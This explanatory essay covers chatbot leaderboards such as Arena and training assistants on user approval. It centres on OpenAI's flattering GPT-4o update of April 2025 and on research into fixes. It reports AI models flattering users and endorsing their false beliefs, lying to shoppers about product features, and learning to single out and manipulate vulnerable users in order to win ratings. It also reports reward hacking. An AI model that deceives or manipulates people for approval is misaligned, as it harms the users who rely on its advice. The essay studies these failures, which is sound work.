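Arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Contrary Research, Arena doesn't count votes cast after people have seen the names.

Arena turns the votes into scores in much the same way as a preference model does, except that it scores whole models instead of single answers. On its scale, if model A scores *a* and model B scores *b*, the predicted chance that A wins is

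1 / (1 + 10^(−(*a* − *b*)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means the higher-rated model should win 64 percent of the time. With a lead of 20 points, it should win only 53 percent of the time, so a model can rank several places above another even though most people would hardly notice the difference. It takes roughly 1,200 votes between two models to distinguish a 53 percent chance of winning from an even one. Arena has plenty of votes, so random error is a smaller problem for it than it was for Hooper's telephone interviewers.

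*Arena as Nielsen for LLMs*, by Sacra, which does research for investors, compares Arena to television ratings because AI companies pay for access to a standing group of people whose choices it records. Companies that sell data labelling instead hire people for each task. By mid-2026 Arena had about 10 million visitors a month and had collected 82 million votes from 700 million conversations, or about one vote for every nine conversations. Google's developers left a thumbs rating in 2 percent of their conversations, compared with 19 percent for BlenderBot 3's users.

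Arena is less like Nielsen in other ways. Nielsen recruits its panel to resemble the population, while anyone can vote on Arena. Arena's voters are probably more interested in AI than most people, and a company's supporters could vote for its model if they learned to recognise its style. Nielsen also sells its ratings to networks, which want high figures, and to advertisers, which pay more for airtime when the figures are high. Arena's paying customers are largely the companies it ranks. Each wants its rivals to score lower, which gives Arena some reason to be fair between them, but none of them gains if Arena finds that people overrate chatbots in general.

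The ranking matters to these companies. LMArena told its visitors that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained" and which models companies release.

### Style, private tests and Llama 4

Longer answers with more headings, lists and bold type tend to win more votes on Arena. In August 2024 its researchers introduced a correction called style control. It adds the differences in length and formatting to the formula for predicting a vote:

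1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + *cd*)).

Here *d* is the difference in style between the two answers, and *c* is how much that difference usually sways voters. Arena estimates *c* from all the votes together. The scores *a* and *b* reflect what style doesn't explain. When Arena first applied the correction, some small models that wrote long, neatly formatted answers fell in the ranking. The correction may also remove some real quality from the scores, since an answer can be longer because it is more complete.

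The best-known case of tuning a model for Arena came in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. Meta advertised an Arena score that put the model in second place, and mentioned in its announcement that the score belonged to an experimental chat version. Meta had not released that version, which gave long, cheerful answers full of emoji. When Arena ranked the downloadable version, it came in around 32nd. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised to appeal to voters. It published more than 2,000 of that model's contests so that people could judge for themselves, and said it was changing its policies to prevent such confusion.

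Later that month, researchers from several universities and Cohere, which also makes models, published *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that Arena let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best result, and that Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Television networks had similarly left their weak nights out of the average.

Some of the advantage is luck. If 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each measured score by about 5 points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average. That is worth only one or two extra wins in a hundred, but it can be enough to overtake a close rival. Arena could remove this part of the advantage by ignoring the test votes and scoring the winner on new ones. A company with 27 attempts would still have the advantage of learning which style voters like best.

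*The Leaderboard Illusion* also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's contests, while 83 models with freely available weights had together received less than a third. A company with more of this data can train its models on the kinds of questions that Arena's visitors ask. Arena replied that the paper contained errors, that any company could submit models for testing, and that it was not unfair for some companies to submit more than others. It also defended private tests as a way for companies to learn which version of a model people prefer. That is a reasonable purpose for a test, but choosing versions this way makes the published ranking harder to trust as a measure of anything other than what people prefer.

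Arena has since made style control its standard view. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists it as the default for the text ranking of 28 October 2026. A company now gains less from padding its answers with lists and headings. But style control corrects only for length and formatting, so an answer can still win by agreeing with the voter. In the experiments on flattery, endorsing answers were no less persuasive when written in a neutral, machine-like style.

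## What happened when assistants were trained on user approval?

Votes on Arena influence which model a company releases, but training on approval changes the model itself and can turn a mild user preference into a strong tendency in the assistant.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

If a preference model scores the answer that a person chose at *a* and the rejected answer at *b*, the developer adjusts the model to reduce its loss, which measures how badly it predicted the choice:

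loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))).

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point. If 60 percent of raters choose a flattering answer over a candid one, the average loss is lowest when the flattering answer leads by 0.41 points (the natural logarithm of 60/40), whatever the raters' reasons for choosing it.

A company that also predicts thumbs can add that prediction to its main reward as a weighted sum:

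total reward = (1 − *w*) × main reward + *w* × thumbs reward,

where *w* is the proportion of the weight that goes to thumbs. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer's total is 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The two are equal when *w* is one-third, so flattery wins once thumbs carry more than a third of the weight.

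Near that point, a small change in the weight can have a large effect. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from where it started. In the ideal case, training then changes the odds of the flattering answer as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(*β* × reward gap),

where *β* is how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose the model gave the flattering answer 20 percent of the time before training, and *β* is 50. With 30 percent of the weight on thumbs, the flattering answer trails by 0.02 points and its frequency falls to 8 percent. With 40 percent, it leads by 0.04 points and its frequency rises to 65 percent.

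### When training amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this relationship to work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. The paper divides the model's possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of e^(*β* × reward) is higher for the agreeing answers than for the corrections. When training optimizes weakly for reward (small *β*), this condition holds if the agreeing answers have a higher average reward. When training optimizes strongly (large *β*), a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough, even if the corrections have a higher average reward.

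The size of the change is also proportional to the share of answers that agreed with the user before this training, multiplied by the share that corrected the user. That product is 0.25 for a model that agreed half the time and about 0.01 for one that agreed 1 percent of the time, so a model that already corrected users almost every time changes little.

The reward tends to favour agreement when raters do, but not always, even if raters choose agreement most of the time. Under the standard preference formula, whether the reward favours agreement depends on the average log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the agreeing answer) across pairs of answers. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 58 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 2 percent of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. They choose agreement 52 percent of the time overall, but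 the average log-odds are about −0.1, so the preference model will score corrections slightly higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with the user. They used factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer, and for each one had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on these questions as the number of candidates grew, and less common on the others. Training on preferences can therefore make a model more sycophantic on some questions and more honest on others.

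Their theory assumes unlimited data and perfect training, and these reward models were not trained on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a reason to expect worse results from training on users' own ratings. A thumbs-up always comes from the person who asked the question. If the question contains a mistake, that person probably believes it and may prefer an answer that repeats it, while an independent annotator may know better.

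### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." Weakening that signal would correspond to raising *w* in the example above.

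The new version did well on OpenAI's test questions. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, though these tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just used as a reward in training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It decided that the users' positive reactions outweighed the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

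OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI said the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day.

All of this comes from OpenAI's published explanation. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, also draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. Engineers had made many candidate versions and A/B tested a handful. Four employees said users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

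The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI said in its explanation that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team's discussion never reached the formal test results, but the employees describe a clearer warning than OpenAI does.

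Users who had liked HH in the tests were not typical of those who complained in public. One person who complained had jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. People may enjoy praise for their own ideas until they see the same praise given to a ridiculous one. An A/B test in which each person sees only their own conversations would miss that reaction.

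### What the update shows about thumbs

The two accounts also differ in how firmly they attribute the shift to the reward based on users' thumbs ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI says only that each of the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Neither account compares HH with an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs reward, so the effect of user approval can't be separated from that of the other changes.

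Something other than the thumbs reward may have made ChatGPT flatter people before the April update. The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. OpenAI describes the thumbs reward as an addition in the April update, so GG may have been trained without it.

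GG also matters for judging the harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. They date these cases across the spring and summer of 2025, but HH was in general use for less than a week, so it cannot account for most of them. A collection of cases also cannot show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

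### Return visits and competition

OpenAI had been measuring return visits for two years by then. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm, which it later bought, to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of ChatGPT. Some of his colleagues objected because they had judged their work by how impressive it was, not by how many people used it. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

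A return visit is weak evidence that a person has benefited. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. As with heavy television viewing, heavy use could be a cause of these outcomes or a result of them.

OpenAI released a less validating model in August 2025, and some users found it cold. In October, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

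In early December Altman went further and declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, according to Fortune (2025), which cited The Information and the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, then said on stage that the alert would make the company focus. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* quotes the Journal's report that Altman wanted "better use of user signals" and thought OpenAI should top rankings such as Arena's.

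Tangermann takes this to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if that made its models more sycophantic. But the quoted phrase is ambiguous, since better use of thumbs could mean giving them more weight, filtering out the misleading ones, or relying on them only in tests. The memo is good evidence that competition had made user reactions more important to OpenAI, as it had made ratings more important to networks. It gives little evidence of how the company then trained its models.

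### A trial that changed only the hearts

To measure the effect of training on user approval, Han and colleagues at Meta trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), changing only the weight on approval. Their measure of approval was the hearts that users give to Meta AI's messages. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions, and the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then assigned users to the versions at random and recorded the reactions to about a million prompts for each.

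The version with the smaller weight got 9.7 percent more hearts than the version with none, and the one with the larger weight got 28 percent more. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the larger gain is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. With the margin of error, the smaller gain could be anywhere from 0.7 to 18.7 percent. That range is too narrow because it was calculated as if every prompt were independent, when some people send many prompts and give hearts out of habit. The smaller gain could be due to chance, but the larger one almost certainly isn't.

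The model became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while its answers stayed about the same length. It also learned to say "bye" more often, a word that had made messages in Meta's training data twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The share of answers containing the word rose from 0.72 percent with no weight on hearts to 2.0 percent with the smaller weight and 2.8 percent with the larger. One user who said hello got a farewell in reply, and when another typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts ended their answers with a question about half as often as the original.

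Their helpfulness scores fell by 4 percent with the smaller weight and 16 percent with the larger, and their safety scores also fell. Han and colleagues nevertheless write that training on hearts can maintain helpfulness and safety, which is too favorable a description of the version that gained 28 percent. They preferred the version with the smaller weight.

Because nothing else differed between the versions, the reward for hearts must have caused the change in tone and the extra goodbyes. The loss of helpfulness is harder to interpret, because any third goal takes some training effort away from the first two. A reward for good spelling, for example, might also have lowered the helpfulness score.

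The trial also measured cheerfulness, which differs from sycophancy because a cheerful assistant can still tell a user that a business plan won't work. Han and colleagues did not test whether the versions agreed with more false beliefs, or whether users were better off. But they found that their heart-predicting model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so the reward did little to encourage accuracy. The gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users are least able to check what they are told.

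### Users who are easy to manipulate

An average rating can also hide how a model treats a minority of users. Williams and Carroll trained models on feedback from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, published in November 2024, several months before the GPT-4o update. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everybody else.

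Suppose manipulation raises the chance of a thumbs-up from 50 to 90 percent among the 2 percent of users who are vulnerable, and has no effect on the other 98 percent. The overall rate rises by 0.8 percentage points (0.02 × 40), which a company would see as a small improvement in its A/B test. A tester who was not vulnerable could talk to the model for days without finding anything wrong.

Williams and Carroll decided how their simulated users would respond, so the experiment shows what a model can learn in training when such users exist, but not how many real people are like them or how easily a model could recognise them. The GPT-4o update was a cruder failure because it flattered nearly everyone, and the public noticed within days. A model could have stayed in use much longer if it had flattered only the people most likely to believe it.

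Altman later wrote that there could be serious problems "for a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". After releasing its August model, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 of the 800 million people who use ChatGPT each week. A group too small to noticeably affect an average can therefore still be very large, though these figures do not show that ChatGPT treated anyone in it differently from other users.

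### Meta's twelfth version

The twelfth version of Meta's character model failed for a different reason than GPT-4o. It scored well on one preference model but lowered the depth of engagement. That preference model, like the second one, based on internal conversations, was trained on annotators' choices between answers. Nie and colleagues used predicted thumbs only to pick training examples, so biases in when people press a thumb do not explain the failure.

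The same failure could happen with perfectly careful annotators. Suppose a preference model's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error follow bell curves of equal width. Answers that score two points above average will then be, on average, only one point above average in quality. Training searches for the highest scores, so it selects for errors that raise the score as well as for real improvements. It may also lead to kinds of answer that the annotators never compared, where the errors are larger still.

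Meta's figures show how quickly a preference model can go out of date. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5 percent of the annotators' choices in that month's batch, but only 57.2 percent in October's, when guessing would have got 50. Nie and colleagues responded to the failure by setting a ceiling on the preference rate and watching for disagreement between the two preference models. The next three versions raised engagement again.

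Emoji use had also jumped in the eleventh and twelfth versions, and Meta changed its guidelines for annotators to reduce it. But emoji alone can't explain the drop, because the eleventh version had raised engagement depth by 18.2 percent.

Meta wanted to increase engagement, and seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch did so. The fourteenth version, for example, increased the breadth of engagement by 8.8 percent and its depth by 11.2 percent. The models' refusals of harmless requests also fell from over 20 percent of answers to under 5 percent, which users would presumably consider an improvement too.

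The version Meta launched did worse at mathematics and programming than the general-purpose Llama model of the same size. It scored 50.5 percent on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 68.0 percent for the Llama model, and 66.6 percent on a programming test, compared with 86.0 percent. This may not matter much to someone chatting with an invented character. It is also hard to attribute the difference to the pursuit of engagement alone, because Meta changed the training examples as well as the rewards.

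### Sycophancy before anyone votes

If user approval were the main source of sycophancy, models should show little of it before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small models whose makers publish a copy from every stage of training. They measured how often each copy gave up a correct answer when a user objected, how often it sided with a user's stated opinions, and how often it gave socially flattering advice.

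Models trained only on example answers already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase after the example-answer stage came during a final stage that rewarded answers whose correctness could be checked. One model, OLMo 3, sided with users' opinions 81.8 percent of the time before that stage and 93.5 percent after it.

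This is strong evidence that preferences don't cause all sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because these models learned from fixed collections of paired answers, and their makers did not keep adjusting them to please the users of a popular product. The result also fits Shapira and colleagues' theory that training can amplify agreement only if the model already agrees some of the time. Earlier stages of training could create the habit of agreeing, and rewarding thumbs-up ratings could strengthen it.

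Researchers do not yet agree on which habits come from which stage of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 copies of models from five families. After only their initial training on text, all the models already gave weight to a claim in the question, and more weight if the claim came from a professor. But they mostly kept their answers when a user simply replied that they were wrong. After further training, every model changed its answers more often in response to such replies.

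Yang and colleagues found nearly the reverse for objections. In all three of their models, the finished version gave up correct answers less often than the version with only initial training. But they used objections that grew more forceful, adding reasons and citations, and had another model judge the written replies, while Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and a bare objection. Yao and colleagues also point out that a model may change its answer less often because it was surer to begin with, even if the user's claim influences it just as much.

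In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for a bias toward agreement in the preferences themselves by grading answers in three public collections of human choices. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 28.4 percent of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8 percent, a gap of 8.6 points. In a collection from annotators in five countries, who were chosen to represent diverse values, the gap was 1.5 points. But many of the positive gaps came from cases where the user's claim was valid, so agreeing with it was right.

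The exception matters most for assistants that learn from their users. When people made unfounded moral claims or claims about their relationships, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the annotators in five countries preferred the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Arena voters ask their own questions, as do users who give a thumbs up or down, so this result fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture. But the two groups also saw different questions and answers, so the comparison is not a clean test.

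Bhattacharjee and colleagues also produced a little sycophancy without human votes, by training a small model on grades from another AI system. When the grading instructions stressed values such as empathy and social harmony, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect.

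Giving models information about the user had a larger effect and required no training. Across 14 models, placing a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The GPT-4o update changed how ChatGPT used memory as well as adding the thumbs reward, so memory may have caused some of the flattery that critics blamed on the reward. OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

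## Which corrections have worked for assistants?

Dropping thumbs-up ratings from training would not eliminate sycophancy, because it can also come from earlier stages of training or from an assistant's memory of the user. Developers have tried several other corrections, including stricter release decisions and different ways of collecting feedback, but few have had a controlled test on a product that people use.

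### A veto over good user metrics

A week after it released the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI promised to change how it decides on releases. It said the tests that could block a launch had previously mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It had used tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. OpenAI committed to explicitly approving each model's behaviour, and to blocking a launch over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality, even if the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was its testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process.

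A veto can reject a model that a weighted score would favor. Suppose a company gives a new model +3 for user ratings and −2 for sycophancy. If the company adds the two, the model gets a positive total of +1. If it rejects any model that scores below −1 on sycophancy, this one fails however much users like it.

The April failure is the main evidence that a veto would help, since some testers sensed a problem with an update that had done well in the A/B test. But one case is weak evidence of how reliable testers are. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and only the company knows how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If that happens often, a strict veto would also block real improvements.

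OpenAI also planned to let some users opt in to an "alpha" phase and comment on a model before its launch. This should bring complaints in earlier, but people who volunteer to try unfinished software are unlikely to resemble the users most easily misled by flattery.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI has kept these promises, because the public does not normally see a model that a company decides not to release. In July 2025, four former US government technologists noted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. They asked how the April update had scored on OpenAI's internal tests and what score a model needed for release.

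OpenAI's later conduct is mixed evidence. The less validating model it released in August 2025 fits the promise. The "Code Orange" that followed in October, with its goal of more daily users, suggests that user numbers still mattered a lot. Neither shows what OpenAI does when a sycophancy test and an A/B test give conflicting results for the same model.

### Giving thumbs less power

Meta kept using its users' reactions, but only to help choose examples for its next character model to imitate. For each message from real conversations, it ranked several answers by their preference-model scores and predicted user reactions, and kept the best one if it scored above a threshold. Nie and colleagues also tried predicting "love" reactions, thumbs-down and written feedback, but found that only predictions of a thumbs-up and of a continued conversation were reliable enough to use.

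Choosing examples in this way limits how much one round of training can strengthen a bad habit. Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers contain an affectionate goodbye, and Meta generates eight answers to each message. Even if the ranking always put answers with a goodbye first, only 7.7 percent of the chosen examples would contain one (1 − 0.99⁸), because the other sets would have none. By contrast, training that rewarded every goodbye could teach the model to say one almost every time.

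But the limit applies only to a single round. If the next model said goodbye in 7.7 percent of its answers and Meta repeated the process, the figure could reach 47 percent. So a company that trains a new version every month or two still has to watch for habits that build up from one version to the next.

Meta tracks features such as length, formatting, emoji and phrases like "I feel like", and compares how often they appear in the answers annotators chose and in those they rejected. If the difference is large, the preference model may learn to reward the feature itself. Meta filters out pairs of answers that differ too much in length or number of emoji, and checks the model again after each stage of training.

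In these checks, for example, "OMG" appeared in 4.1 percent of answers, "LOL" in 3.3 percent and "mind blown" in 3.2 percent. Meta wrote a program to remove such phrases from the training examples and from the conversations used in reinforcement learning. Repetitive phrases in live conversations then fell by 60 percent.

Correcting the reward may not be enough. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from answers before the preference model scored them, so it could not reward emoji. The average number of emoji per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers concluded that the assistant was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. An assistant might pick up flattery in the same way, from conversations in which an earlier version had flattered the user.

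Counting works less well for sycophancy, because a program can find every emoji, but somebody has to know that the user is wrong to recognise undue agreement. The main measures Meta lists include refusals, preachiness and positive sentiment, but not sycophancy. The share of answers with positive sentiment rose from about 45 to 60 percent over the 15 versions, which Meta presents as an improvement. It may be one, but the share would also have risen if the characters had started praising bad ideas.

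Meta's restrictions may have helped it recover after its twelfth version failed, but it introduced several safeguards at about the same time, so the effect of each is unknown. The safeguards were also meant to protect engagement, and even one that does this well may not help a user who would be better off closing the app.

### Asking after the consequences

Users who rate advice immediately are partly rating their forecast of how things will turn out, which the advice itself can distort. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. A suitable television would be worth 1 point to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. If the assistant falsely says that a model has 8K, the shopper may feel 90 percent sure that it is suitable and expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points. If the assistant tells the truth, the shopper buys nothing and gets 0 points. An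 immediate rating therefore favors the lie, even though the shopper ends up with −1 point once the television arrives.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether collecting ratings after the outcome would remove this incentive. They trained small assistants on ratings from customers simulated by a larger language model. Each customer asked about three products whose features only the assistant could see, and decided whether to buy one. Some customers rated the assistant straight away, while others first learned whether their purchase met their needs.

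When the assistants were trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while the benefit they received fell below zero. One of these assistants claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. An assistant trained with hindsight told the customer that none of the televisions had 8K.

The researchers then randomly assigned 200 real people to one of two assistants, which differed only in when the ratings they trained on were given. Participants rated their assistant once before and once after learning whether their purchase was suitable.

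| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared only the immediate ratings would have seen no real difference between an assistant that misled people and one that served them well. The experiment is some of the clearest evidence for any of the corrections, because it changed one thing and measured whether people were better off.

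Shopping for a television with 8K is an easy case, however, because the television either has it or doesn't, and the participants read answers the models had written in advance. The consequences of advice about a marriage or a career may take years to appear and may never be clear. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such cases would need more elaborate simulations.

An assistant scored on simulated outcomes can't raise its score by making false promises, because the simulator's input doesn't include what the assistant told the customer. But the simulator can be inaccurate. If it is built on the assumption that angry letters usually persuade landlords, it will reward an assistant for encouraging customers to send them.

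The effect outside shopping was also small. On a general test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685. It scored 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training with hindsight.

A company could avoid simulation by asking real users a week later how the assistant's advice had worked out. This would be closer to the appreciation scores the BBC collected after broadcasts, and it might pick up the regret that Sharma and colleagues saw among people who had sent messages Claude wrote for them. It would also be slow and would cover only people willing to reply. Someone who lost a friend or a flat after following the advice may have stopped using the assistant, so the results could miss the worst outcomes.

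### Asking somebody else

Developers can also rely on trained annotators instead of users. Meta does this for its main reward because it can control what annotators see and what it asks them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison suggested that annotators may also be less drawn to flattery than the people who asked the questions.

Using several raters for each answer also makes progress easier to see. In Nie and colleagues' test with three annotators, training seemed to raise a preference model's accuracy by about one percentage point when measured against a single annotator's choices, but by about four points when measured against choices all three agreed on.

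Better raters can't make up for being asked the wrong question. Meta asks its annotators which answer is more engaging, so a careful annotator will pick the more engaging answer even if it is worse for the user. Raters asked about accuracy or the user's interests might choose differently, though they would know less about the user's life than the user does.

Human judgments are expensive, so developers increasingly use language models as judges. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit faulty rewards, argue that this doesn't remove the problem. Instead of learning what pleases people, the assistant learns what the judge scores highly, including any errors the judge makes consistently. They see a related weakness in rewards for answers that a program can check. Such a reward measures whether a sum is right, but not whether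 the reasoning was honest or how the assistant treated the person who asked.

### Written standards

Raters and automated judges need to know what a good answer is. OpenAI sets this out in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI uses whether an answer follows the Spec as one of the reward signals in training.

A written rule against sycophancy did not prevent the April 2025 failure. According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI's Model Spec already included the rule "don't be sycophantic" when the company released the update, but the company was not yet testing for sycophancy.

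The earlier Spec said that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrased the question. That rule could easily have led to a test, because a tester can ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with a mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the facts change. The Spec's guidance on personal work was vaguer. It told the assistant to be a "firm sounding board" and not a sponge that gives out praise, and people will disagree about where one becomes the other.

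In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Under the Spec, a model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

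The new text addresses the difference between approval and benefit. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the cases they did not foresee, but one that privately decides what someone "really" wants may become paternalistic. Under the Spec, the model should consider how the user would respond to relevant information or with more time to think. The Spec's example is an angry email that the sender might later regret. The model can point this out, but it should not treat its guess about the user's later decision as a decision the user has already made.

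An assistant that followed this advice would tell the tenant in the earlier example that they might lose the flat if they sent the letter, and would help send it if they still wanted to. This resembles hindsight feedback, except that the user considers the consequences before acting. It also respects the argument that people should decide for themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that training models to obey only instructions OpenAI considers good for society would make the company a judge of morality on a very broad scale.

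Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the new Spec is similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so do little to teach a model what to do in hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI removed or played down passages about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity when it retired its guidance on style. If he is right that these passages were about more than style, the revision could make the models less warm without making them more honest.

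OpenAI concedes that the behaviour of its models still falls short of the Spec, and it is experimenting with other methods of teaching them its values. A public standard still gives critics something definite to hold a company to. But the Spec also contains commitments about what OpenAI intends when it trains a model, and outsiders can't check those by talking to ChatGPT.

### Measuring sycophancy

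Anthropic has published sycophancy scores for two of its recent models. It defines sycophancy as unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition, and uses an automated audit to score it from 1 to 10, where lower is better. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that over roughly 4,000 investigations of each model, Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and the newer Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60.

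The difference is small but probably not due to chance. Even if the individual scores were as widely spread as the scale allows, the margin of error on the difference would be only about 0.10, assuming the investigations were independent.

A low average can hide serious cases. A model would average 1.60 if 60 percent of its conversations scored 2 and the rest scored 1, a difference most people would hardly notice. It would also average 1.60 if one conversation in 15 scored 10 and the rest scored 1. The second model would be much more dangerous, especially if the bad conversations were with vulnerable users, as in Williams and Carroll's experiment. The full distribution of scores would show which model a company has.

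Anthropic is also evaluating its own work, and its definition covers only sycophancy that the user didn't ask for. Such an audit may miss flattery of a user who describes a quarrel and plainly hopes for support, which is the situation where flattery did harm in the *Science* experiments.

Outside researchers can run their own tests, since anyone can question a public model. Georgetown Law points to two free sets of test questions, one released by Anthropic. But researchers have no agreed scale, so conflicting results, like those of Yang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues, are hard to reconcile. A developer can also train a model on public test questions, by accident or on purpose, and improve its score more than its behaviour.

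Testing for sycophancy may lead to forms of it that are harder to detect. Georgetown Law reports that experts worry later models will flatter people more skilfully than the April 2025 update did. An assistant could stop calling users' ideas brilliant but still leave out the strongest objections to them, and its score would improve on a test that measures praise.

Nobody outside a company can test its user metrics in this way. To judge them, an outsider would need to know how many users rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which ratings the company discards and how much weight it gives the rest in training. Thumbs ratings and return visits appear to have no equivalent of the audits used to accredit broadcast ratings.

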